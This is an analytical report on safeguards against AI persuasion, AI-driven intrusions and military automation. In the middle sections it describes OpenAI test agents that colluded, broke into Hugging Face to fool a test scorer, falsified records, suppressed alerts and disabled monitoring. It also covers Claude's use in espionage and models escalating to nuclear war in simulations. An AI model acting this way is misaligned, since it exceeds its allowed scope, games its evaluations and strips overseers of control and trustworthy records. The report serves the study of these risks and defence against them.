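A rough calculation shows how much a trusted channel could matter. If a Telegram channel somehow drew all of its 20,000 followers into a conversation as effective as the open one in Velez and colleagues' experiment, it would change about 4,200 votes. If a chatbot with 50 million users shifted only 1 per cent of them, it would change 500,000 votes.

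### Which safeguards cover both dangers

The verdicts in this table are judgements, since researchers have tested few of these measures against either danger and none against both.

| Safeguard | A foreign state swaying a public | An AI swaying its users or overseers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing foreign accounts | Good, once someone finds them | None |
| Labelling sources | Partial | Little |
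| Proof of where content came from | Partial, better as more cameras support it | Little |
| Advance warnings | Good in tests | Partial |
| A second AI as adviser | Partial | Good if it is really independent |
| Approval by several people | Protects officials, not voters | Good if they judge separately |

#### Measures that depend on the source

Foreign operators whose accounts are removed can open others. OpenAI could ban the Chinese and Russian users because they were using its product. But in a plan for covert operations that OpenAI had described earlier, the Chinese side emphasised running open-weight models on its own machines, where no American company can switch them off.

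Removing foreign accounts would not stop a domestic AI assistant from persuading its users. Platforms would do better to look for fake accounts than foreign ones, because a rogue AI might run fake accounts too. Bernardi and colleagues suggest verifying that social media users are human, which would work against fake accounts run by either a foreign state or a rogue AI. Verification would not affect an assistant that openly presents itself as an AI.

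Labels have a similar weakness. Telling people that a message comes from a Russian broadcaster gives them a reason to doubt it, but telling them it comes from an AI may not. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and participants in the *Nature* study changed their views even though they knew they were talking to an AI. A label can also be lost when a chatbot repeats a claim, as happened when one repeated the Texas story without mentioning the account that had posted it.

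Content provenance is a technical way to prove where a file came from. A camera computes a short code from an image file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and if someone alters a single pixel, the code no longer matches. A valid signature shows that a particular device produced the file, but the scene could still have been staged. Most real videos still carry no such record.

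Provenance signatures become useful against fabricated videos only after most honest producers have adopted them. If a viewer thinks a video is as likely to be fake as real, and then finds that it has no signature, the chance that it is fake rises from 50 per cent to just 53 per cent when 10 per cent of real videos have signatures and fakes never do. When 95 per cent of real videos have them, the chance rises to 95 per cent. Signatures offer very little protection against a trusted assistant, because the user already knows where the advice came from, and the signature on a misleading briefing would be valid.

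#### Warning people in advance

A short warning seems to help people resist persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Everyone then talked to a model that was trying to change their political views. The warning reduced this change by 48 per cent. Also telling participants which side the model would argue made no clear difference, so a warning may work even when nobody knows the manipulator's aims, as may be the case with a misaligned AI.

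However, participants read the warning just before a single conversation. An official who sees the same notice above every reply for a year will probably stop reading it. The effects of training might last longer. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) draws on a theory from 1961 that exposure to weakened arguments builds resistance to stronger ones, much as a vaccine does. In one field experiment, researchers showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos with mild examples of manipulation. The paper recommends letting people experience AI's failures first-hand. A safety team could practise with a model instructed to mislead them, then find out which false claims they had accepted.

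Suspicion can do harm when the AI is right. An official who has learned to distrust the assistant might ignore a true warning about an outbreak. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they did not test whether their warning also made people resist good advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus among academic economists, with instructions not to fabricate evidence, and suspicion of bias made people less likely to accept the experts' view.

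#### A second AI as adviser

Buterin proposed countering persuasion by giving people their own AI advisers. Here, an adviser is loyal if it puts its user's aims above those of its developer or of the AI it is checking. People cannot easily check an AI's claims alone. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. AI models do better. In the 2025 study, a model that could search the web rated claims much as professional fact-checkers did, with a correlation of 0.84.

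Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A briefing can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a failed test, so the adviser has to see the original evidence as well as the first AI's summary.

The adviser also has to fail in different cases from the AI it checks. Suppose an AI can persuade an official of something false 20 per cent of the time, and an independent adviser catches 70 per cent of these cases. The official is then misled 6 per cent of the time. If the adviser shares the first AI's fault in half of the cases and gives no warning, this rises to 13 per cent. Demski's doubt about hundreds of companies training similar systems on similar data applies here too.

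Buying AI advisers from two companies may not be enough. In the Texas case, Google's and Microsoft's assistants made the same mistake, presumably because both relied on the web, where no rebuttal had appeared yet. A voter who checked one assistant's answer with the other would have become more confident in a false claim. In such cases, an adviser that says it has found only one thin source would be more useful than one that always gives an answer.

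An agency could protect its officials more cheaply by limiting its assistant's briefings to a page and making staff wait before acting on them. Holding an AI to human length and pace reduced its persuasiveness by nearly a third, and this measure does not require trusting a second AI. A foreign state would not obey such limits, so they would mainly protect against persuasion by the agency's own assistant.

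#### Approval by several people

An agency can require several people to agree on important decisions, such as giving an AI control of a power grid. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who look for limits that would hold even against a superintelligence, also mention shared secrets. Engineers can split a key so that it works only when enough holders combine their parts, which prevents one persuaded official from acting without the others.

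Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of persuading any one of four approvers. If they judge independently, its chance of persuading all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. But if all four rely on the same AI-written briefing, a briefing that fools one will probably fool the rest. The chance of persuading all four can then approach 20 per cent, in which case requiring four approvals would protect the agency little more than requiring one.

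Even occasional reliance on a shared briefing greatly increases the risk that all the approvers are fooled. If they use one for a tenth of decisions, and it then fools either all of them or none, the overall risk is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.16, or about 2.1 per cent. That is 13 times the risk if they always judge independently.

Repeated attempts are also a problem. If an AI could submit the same request 100 times, and each attempt were independent, it would have about a 15 per cent chance of getting the request past four independent approvers at least once. A refusal should therefore lead to an investigation.

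Requiring everyone's agreement also blocks good decisions. If each of four approvers wrongly refuses a sound request 5 per cent of the time, only 81 per cent of sound requests get through. Accepting three votes out of four raises this to almost 99 per cent, but it increases the AI's chance of getting approval from 0.16 to 2.7 per cent. An agency might use the looser rule for routine purchases and the stricter one for anything it could not reverse.

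In practice, independence means the approvers see the raw evidence, use different assistants or none, and record a decision before they talk to one another. Otherwise the first person the AI persuades may persuade the others, who have less reason to be on guard against a colleague.

Requiring several people to approve a decision is the safeguard that carries over best between foreign states and AI systems, as long as the target is an official. If four officials must approve, a foreign service or AI system that bribes or deceives one of them still has to win over the other three. Dividing a decision among many people protects voters much less. Millions of people decide an election, but a campaign needs to move only enough of them to change the result, and a single video can reach many of them.

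### When protection becomes control of speech

A government that protects the public from manipulation has to decide what counts as manipulation, and it may be tempted to include its critics. The campaign about data centres shows how this could happen, because its posts linked to genuine news stories and many Americans do worry about their electricity bills. Removing the fake accounts leaves those people free to complain, but removing the argument or treating everyone who makes it as a Chinese agent would silence them. OpenAI also has an interest in this debate because it needs the data centres.

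The safeguards differ in how much power they give the state. Rules about who must approve an official decision, or how long an AI's briefing may be, bind only the government. A general warning is neutral. Provenance data is fairly harmless if it is voluntary and identifies a device, but a law that made every video traceable to a person would endanger whistleblowers. Bans on false or foreign-sounding content are the most dangerous.

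It is less clear whether audits of chatbots would protect against both foreign states and misaligned AI. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. But someone has to define a neutral answer, and a government with that power could pressure companies to favour the government's views. Instead, several independent groups could publish their questions and results and let readers judge. Such audits would work less well against an AI that behaves differently when it recognises a test, or one that misleads only its own overseers.

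Leaving all of this to companies isn't obviously safer. The U.S. administration has scaled back its efforts against foreign disinformation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry was weakening before the November elections. Government can share what it knows about a foreign campaign, and who is behind it, without the power to delete anything.

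Governments have a reason besides free speech to avoid central control of information, which is that AI may be misaligned. A ministry that screened everything its citizens read would need AI to do the work. That AI might block much of a rival's propaganda, but if it were misaligned, it could also remove the first reports of its own misbehaviour.

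## Two real intrusions, one run for a state and one that no one ordered

A company can receive clear signs that its AI is misbehaving and still let it continue. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity in the systems where the company trains and tests its models. The staff traced it to AI agents taking a cybersecurity test and decided the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

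Nobody had ordered that attack. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had caught a group working for the Chinese state using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. The crisis exercises and the tests of AI attackers only simulated such events, but in these two cases defenders had to deal with real intrusions.

### The campaign run for a state

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of data to take. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours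 and its operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It is unclear how much the other targets' defences helped, because Claude's errors also hindered its operators. Its reports overstated what it had found, and some described obtaining passwords that did not work. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, and it published little about how the targets protected themselves.

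Over ten days, however, the company banned the group's accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. The group could still have switched to an open-weight model, and the targets would then have had to rely on their own defences.

SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". Anthropic did not publish the evidence for this conclusion, so outsiders cannot check it. The bans did not depend on the attribution, because Anthropic would have had good reason to close an account used to break into government agencies, whoever had opened it.

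### Who knew what in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

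The two companies pieced together what had happened over the following days.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11–13 | Agents compromise production systems. Staff cut off their access on the 13th. | Nobody connects the agents with an attack on Hugging Face. |
| 16 | The company discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. | Staff have yet to discover their agents' role. |
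| 17 | The company is still assessing the damage. | Staff contact Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 | The attacker is still unknown. | An alert reveals suspicious activity in OpenAI's research systems. |
| 20 | Staff confirm that they have already revoked some of the credentials OpenAI has found. | Staff make the link and begin containment. |
| 21 | The company now knows who was responsible. | OpenAI publishes its role. |

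According to OpenAI, its staff made the link while cleaning up after the alert of 19 July. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these during its own response, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had already dealt with.

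The server name alone would have been weak evidence, since an intruder can plant a false trail or attack through another victim's computers. The matching credentials made the case much stronger, but Hugging Face learned of them only because OpenAI contacted it, which a hostile government might not have done. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, attribution came nine days after the first production systems were compromised and a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

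### What ended the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system for sorting security alerts first revealed the intrusion by connecting signals from different parts of the network. Staff then closed the flaws the agents had used to enter, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. They checked the company's published software for tampering and found none. They also brought in outside investigators and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

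The alerts could have prompted action sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several layers of monitoring had produced signals, but the system had not given them high enough priority for anyone to connect them during the attack. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its procedures so that a serious alert reaches a staff member within minutes on any day. A fast response matters more against AI agents than against a human intruder, because these agents carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions in a few days, or several a minute.

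Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, as KQED reported, but the attack had already weakened by the time the company cut off access on 13 July. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs, including those of every central coordinator it had identified, ended at about the same time early on 12 July, and activity fell sharply afterwards. METR doesn't know why the runs ended.

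The damage was small compared with the access the agents had gained. They had administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer data Hugging Face confirmed they accessed was five datasets containing solutions to cybersecurity tests. A state with the same access might have tampered with AI models that other organisations download, or stayed hidden for months. The agents did less damage than they could have, in large part because their aims were narrow. The small loss is therefore a poor guide to *b*, the defences' effect against a rogue AI.

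### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack because reading thousands of recorded actions by hand would have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models through their developers' services. The requests contained real attack code, and the safety filters rejected them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

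The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, and none of the stolen credentials in the records had to leave the company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported this on 20 July, the day before OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents. Those agents had been running with reduced safeguards, while the safeguards on American models had blocked the company from using them to study the attack.

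This is awkward for governments that want to keep AI's hacking abilities away from rivals. Filters on commercial models can slow a criminal or a foreign spy, but they can also slow a hospital's security team during an attack, when the attacker may have a model without filters. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they could run themselves, and to test it before they needed it.

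Another remedy is to vet defenders in advance. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the attack and offered its models to help the company improve its defences. A water company could apply for such access before any attack, but it couldn't use a hosted model if the attack cut its internet connection. A model on its own computers would still work, but the company would need suitable hardware and someone who knew how to use the model. Unlike a backup generator, a capable open-weight model published for defenders is also available to attackers.

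### Whether the attacker's identity mattered

| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | A Chinese state-sponsored group, with Claude doing most of the work | Nobody. About 700 OpenAI agents acted without orders. |
| Motive | Collecting intelligence | Learning how to fool a test's scorer |
| Defences that mattered | Detecting misuse, banning accounts and warning targets | AI-assisted alerts, revoking credentials and rebuilding machines |
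| How attribution was reached | Anthropic's investigation, with its evidence unpublished | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials and other traces |
| Who could stop it at the source | The group itself, or Anthropic for as long as the group used Claude | OpenAI |

Hugging Face would have needed to take the same basic steps against a state. Stolen credentials are dangerous whoever holds them, and a compromised machine needs rebuilding whether the intruder wanted military secrets or a better test score. This supports the earlier judgement that defences against outside intruders should carry over fully from a rival's AI to a rogue AI.

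Security specialists who studied the attack gave advice that applies to both. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). One of its authors, writing for the training organisation SANS, recommends rebuilding systems from known clean copies instead of relying on a reconstruction of the attack, because AI attackers can unintentionally produce large amounts of false evidence. Claude's invented findings are an example from the espionage campaign, which people did direct.

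Knowing who the attacker was would have made the most difference at OpenAI, which could have shut the agents down a week earlier if Hugging Face had identified them on 13 July. Instead, on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to more of OpenAI's research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. Hugging Face's defences had protected its own systems, but they could not stop the agents from attacking someone else.

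A company that suspected the Chinese government might also reasonably have hesitated to use a Chinese model to analyse the attack. Running the model on isolated computers would stop it from sending data abroad, but not from overlooking evidence if someone had trained it to do so. A company that suspected a misaligned AI would have a similar reason to avoid that AI's help. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search records of the agents' behaviour. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records it examined. The falsifications it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Investigators can reduce these risks by comparing results from unrelated models and keeping a second set of records where an intruder cannot reach them.

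#### When the attacker was already inside

At OpenAI, knowing where the suspicious activity came from may have made the staff too relaxed. On 27 June, they correctly linked it to an evaluation and let the run continue. On 5 July, after a service failed, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found, but testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. If the same evidence had pointed to a foreign intelligence service, the company would presumably have been more cautious about restarting.

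Around 26 May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the company did not connect this with Hugging Face for almost eight weeks. Any sign of the agents was a reason for alarm at Hugging Face because they were outsiders there, whereas at OpenAI they had legitimate accounts and tasks, and strange behaviour during a hacking test was easy to explain away. A defence designed to spot a rival's hackers will miss an AI insider if staff assume that their own systems are only doing their assigned work.

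### How serious a warning it was

The agents briefly fit the definition of a rogue AI, because they pursued unintended goals outside anyone's effective control. They did not cause a loss of control in the stricter sense, because OpenAI regained control without enormous cost. Its containment measures slowed research but did not affect its customers. Those measures were closest to the mildest of Gruetzemacher's three classes, and far less drastic than shutting down the internet or the power grid.

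Even so, switching everything off took time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family by 23 July, then found and shut down another version on 29 July. That was nine days after it had made the link, even though it had full legal control of the computers and strong reason to act.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave a more alarming reading in a personal essay published in August. Compared with the simple cheating on tests documented six months earlier, she felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects AI agents will probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within about six months of the essay. Those agents could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and gain influence as the company handed more work to AI. By then, governments and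 armed forces might also depend on those models. Cotra also fears that later groups of agents will hide more carefully, so people may not get another warning this clear.

Cotra's "50%" is a judgement, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. This incident was still far from the takeover she describes. The agents' actions were aimed at test scores, not power, and in the period METR studied they never found a general way to fool the scorer. They also ran on OpenAI's computers, and their attack weakened when many of their runs ended.

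Their limited aim is only partly reassuring, because an AI can carry out a dangerous attack without wanting to rule anyone. This aim was enough to make hundreds of agents attack another company. Of the agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned task, but thought it would help the group.

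Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. They held back from submitting those answers because they expected the scorer to check how they got them and catch the cheating. OpenAI had not included such a check, but the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and this led them to Hugging Face.

Two cases cannot show how often such attacks happen or how well the same defences would work next time. Most of the evidence comes from companies with reputations to protect. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the period METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's remit did not cover how far the security compromise extended or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

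### California's suit against OpenAI

Once OpenAI had admitted its role, it could be held responsible. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, the Hugging Face attack was the most visible of many failures, although "lost control" in the complaint includes much milder events than it does in this report.

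Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from those practices and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $400,000, though a court might count violations differently. An order to change its practices would probably matter more. Buterin's proposal to make AI companies legally liable relies on the same kind of pressure, which has little effect on a foreign government's hackers.

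OpenAI disputes the focus on one company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. To counter such assurances, the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In July, an alert had enabled OpenAI's staff to switch off the agents.

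## Using AI to automate national defence

An AI that ran a country's air defences would control missiles as well as computers, whereas the agents that were able to disable OpenAI's monitoring had only computers.

Governments want to automate defence because machines can react to a rival's attack faster than people can. But a misaligned AI running those defences would already have weapons, access and its commanders' trust, so it would not have to break in. Automating defence can therefore make a rogue AI more dangerous, which means its *b* in the earlier model can be negative. A hospital generator's *b* is at worst zero, because a generator may turn out to be useless against a rogue AI but can't make one more dangerous.

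### What armed forces are building

In September 2026, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that plans for the command to start operating by 1 October 2027. Creating such a command requires a law, so officials are to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component.

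The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. That mission doesn't require putting an AI in command, but operating so many systems creates pressure to do so, because an army that can assign a pilot to each of 100 drones could hardly do the same for 100,000.

Other projects give AI access to classified information rather than weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial in which AI will help run the Pentagon's classification system.

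Less is publicly known about China's use of AI in defence. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In June 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an AI commander for computer war games and confined it to the laboratory. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not cover air defence, cyber response or drones. American planners who cannot see how much authority China gives its AI may well assume that it is extensive.

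### How automation weakens human control

#### Speed

Suppose 200 drones approach a base over ten minutes, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each target. One operator can check 20, so the base needs ten operators. If it has only one, that person could approve the computer's choices instead, but would have three seconds for each, which is too little time for a meaningful check.

This problem predates modern AI. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew, after its computer classified the plane as an incoming missile. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system had run largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust it.

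The Patriot's computer made an error without being misaligned. Stix and colleagues expect malfunctions to happen sometimes even if researchers solved alignment, so a human check is worth having whether or not they do.

#### One model everywhere

Using one AI model throughout the armed forces is cheaper and makes systems easier to connect, but it also means they could all fail together. Suppose ten commands each use an AI with a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the AIs are independent, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one is misaligned, but only about a 0.4 per cent chance that two or more are. If all ten commands use the same model, the chance of any misalignment is 1 per cent, but a misaligned model would affect every command, leaving no unaffected command to stop the others.

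Using a variety of AI systems makes a small failure more likely but a total failure much less likely. This is usually a good trade-off for an army, because it can recover from losing one command. The Hugging Face attack showed how easily similar agents can go wrong together.

#### Lost manual skills

An air-defence crew that has spent ten years watching a computer choose targets may have neither the practice nor the equipment to take over. Leaders who begin to distrust the AI may then keep it running because they have nothing to replace it with. By contrast, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars but resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. It could do this because sextants still worked and some people still knew how to use them.

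#### Secrecy

Outside testing of AI depends on access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four leading companies let METR examine their most capable internal models and shared non-public information.

Even commercial secrecy can limit what the public learns from such work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. An air force has a stronger reason for secrecy, because an enemy that knows how an interceptor chooses its targets can try to fool it. The government could give a few outside testers security clearances, but other experts still could not check their work.

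An AI that manages classified information could also affect what those testers see. One that works as intended might help them by releasing documents that no longer need protection, but a misaligned one could classify the evidence against itself.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country would lose 100 units in a successful attack by a rival, and that automating its defences cuts the chance of such an attack by 5 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. If the AI in charge is misaligned, however, the country loses an extra 400 units on average. If *m* is the chance of misalignment, automation is worthwhile only if 400*m* is less than 5, so *m* must be below 1.25 per cent.

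The extra loss of 400 from a misaligned AI is an average, since such an AI may never do serious harm. It could, for example, reflect a one-in-four chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 1,600. If the chance of that disaster were one in 40, the average extra loss would be 40, and automation would be worthwhile up to a 12.5 per cent chance of misalignment. Two people could therefore agree on how likely misalignment is and still disagree about automation, if one of them thinks a misaligned AI would usually be caught or would rarely have reason to use its weapons.

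Switching the AI off becomes riskier as people lose the skills to do its work. Suppose that after ten years nobody can run the defences by hand, so switching it off would raise the chance of a successful attack by 30 percentage points instead of 5. Doing so would then make sense only if the chance of misalignment were above 7.5 per cent. A government that thought the chance was 5 per cent would have refused to install the system in the first place, but would now have reason to keep it.

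### Evidence for a figure below 1.25 per cent

Testing looks like a quick way to settle the matter. If an AI passes 239 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1.25 per cent of such tests. An air force could run that many tests in a week.

The failure rate per test is different from the chance that the AI is misaligned. If the AI makes 1,000 decisions in a war, its failure rate per decision has to be below about one in 80,000 to keep the risk of any failure under 1.25 per cent. Showing this would take about 240,000 tests without a failure. Even then, all the tests would involve the same AI, and a misaligned AI that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass them all.

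The rates that companies and institutes have measured also depend heavily on what they count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and none of its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

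Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a separate set of four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. That lowers the rate to one in 120 million, but mostly because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which Claude had little opportunity to attack anyone.

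A military AI that defends networks would probably work in conditions closer to those of the British test, with a hard task, real access and few commercial safeguards. But the 21 per cent is not an estimate of *m*, because overstepping the limits of a test is very different from turning weapons on one's own side.

#### METR's review of a company's estimate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate the danger from a company's own misaligned AI. One of the eight routes to catastrophe it considers is an AI undermining decisions inside a major government. It states its conclusions in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "low", from which a defence minister cannot tell whether the chance is above or below 1.25 per cent. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, the company's overall rating for misalignment rose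 from "very low" to "low".

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples withheld from the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

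A model's limited ability is a weak reason to put it in charge of weapons. Limited ability is reassuring only while it lasts, and an armed force would want the most capable model it could get. Weapons also make up for some of what a model lacks, since an AI not capable enough to take over an air-defence network could still do great harm if it were given control of one. And METR cannot always tell how limited a model is. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although other evidence suggested that the model was roughly on trend.

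Part of Anthropic's argument would also fail in a military setting. The company reasons that a model trying to cause certain reversible kinds of harm would probably have to try many times, so monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring has a 50 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. A missile launch may need only one attempt, and discovering it afterwards would not reverse it.

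Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Better evidence may come, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. A government that needs *m* to be below 1.25 per cent cannot show today that a general-purpose AI with broad authority meets that limit. It has a better chance of reducing the 400, since engineers can check which weapons and networks an AI can reach.

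### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers can also put models in command of imaginary countries and see what they do. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had one model at a time control eight countries for 14 turns. All five models tested tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now far out of date.

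In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Both leaders chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie. The simulation occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

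The table shows how often each model crossed three nuclear thresholds. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an extreme action it had already chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

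GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious, perhaps even too passive. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. But real attacks come with deadlines, and an armed force would be using AI because time was short.

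No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing, although eight of the available actions were concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

These results do not show what the same models would do with real weapons. The models were playing characters, one of them a risk-taking leader, in a game that had to have a winner, and they may have recognised it as a game. Payne did not have people play the game for comparison, but he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

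The simulations do not test for misalignment either, because a model that uses nuclear weapons to win a game may be trying to follow its instructions. An AI that follows instructions but has poor judgement can do a country just as much harm. Estimates of the risk from automation should include both misalignment and poor judgement, which makes the 1.25 per cent even harder to meet.

### Whether a rival's automation forces a country to follow

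The case for automating anyway is that a slower defender loses. A security team that has to wait for a senior officer's approval cannot keep up with AI agents as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face, and a base that has to wait cannot keep up with an attack by hundreds of drones. A rival may also automate its defences even if a country holds back.

Automation might strengthen deterrence too. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more believable because humans have less control over them. But less control also gives people less chance to stop a launch that begins by mistake.

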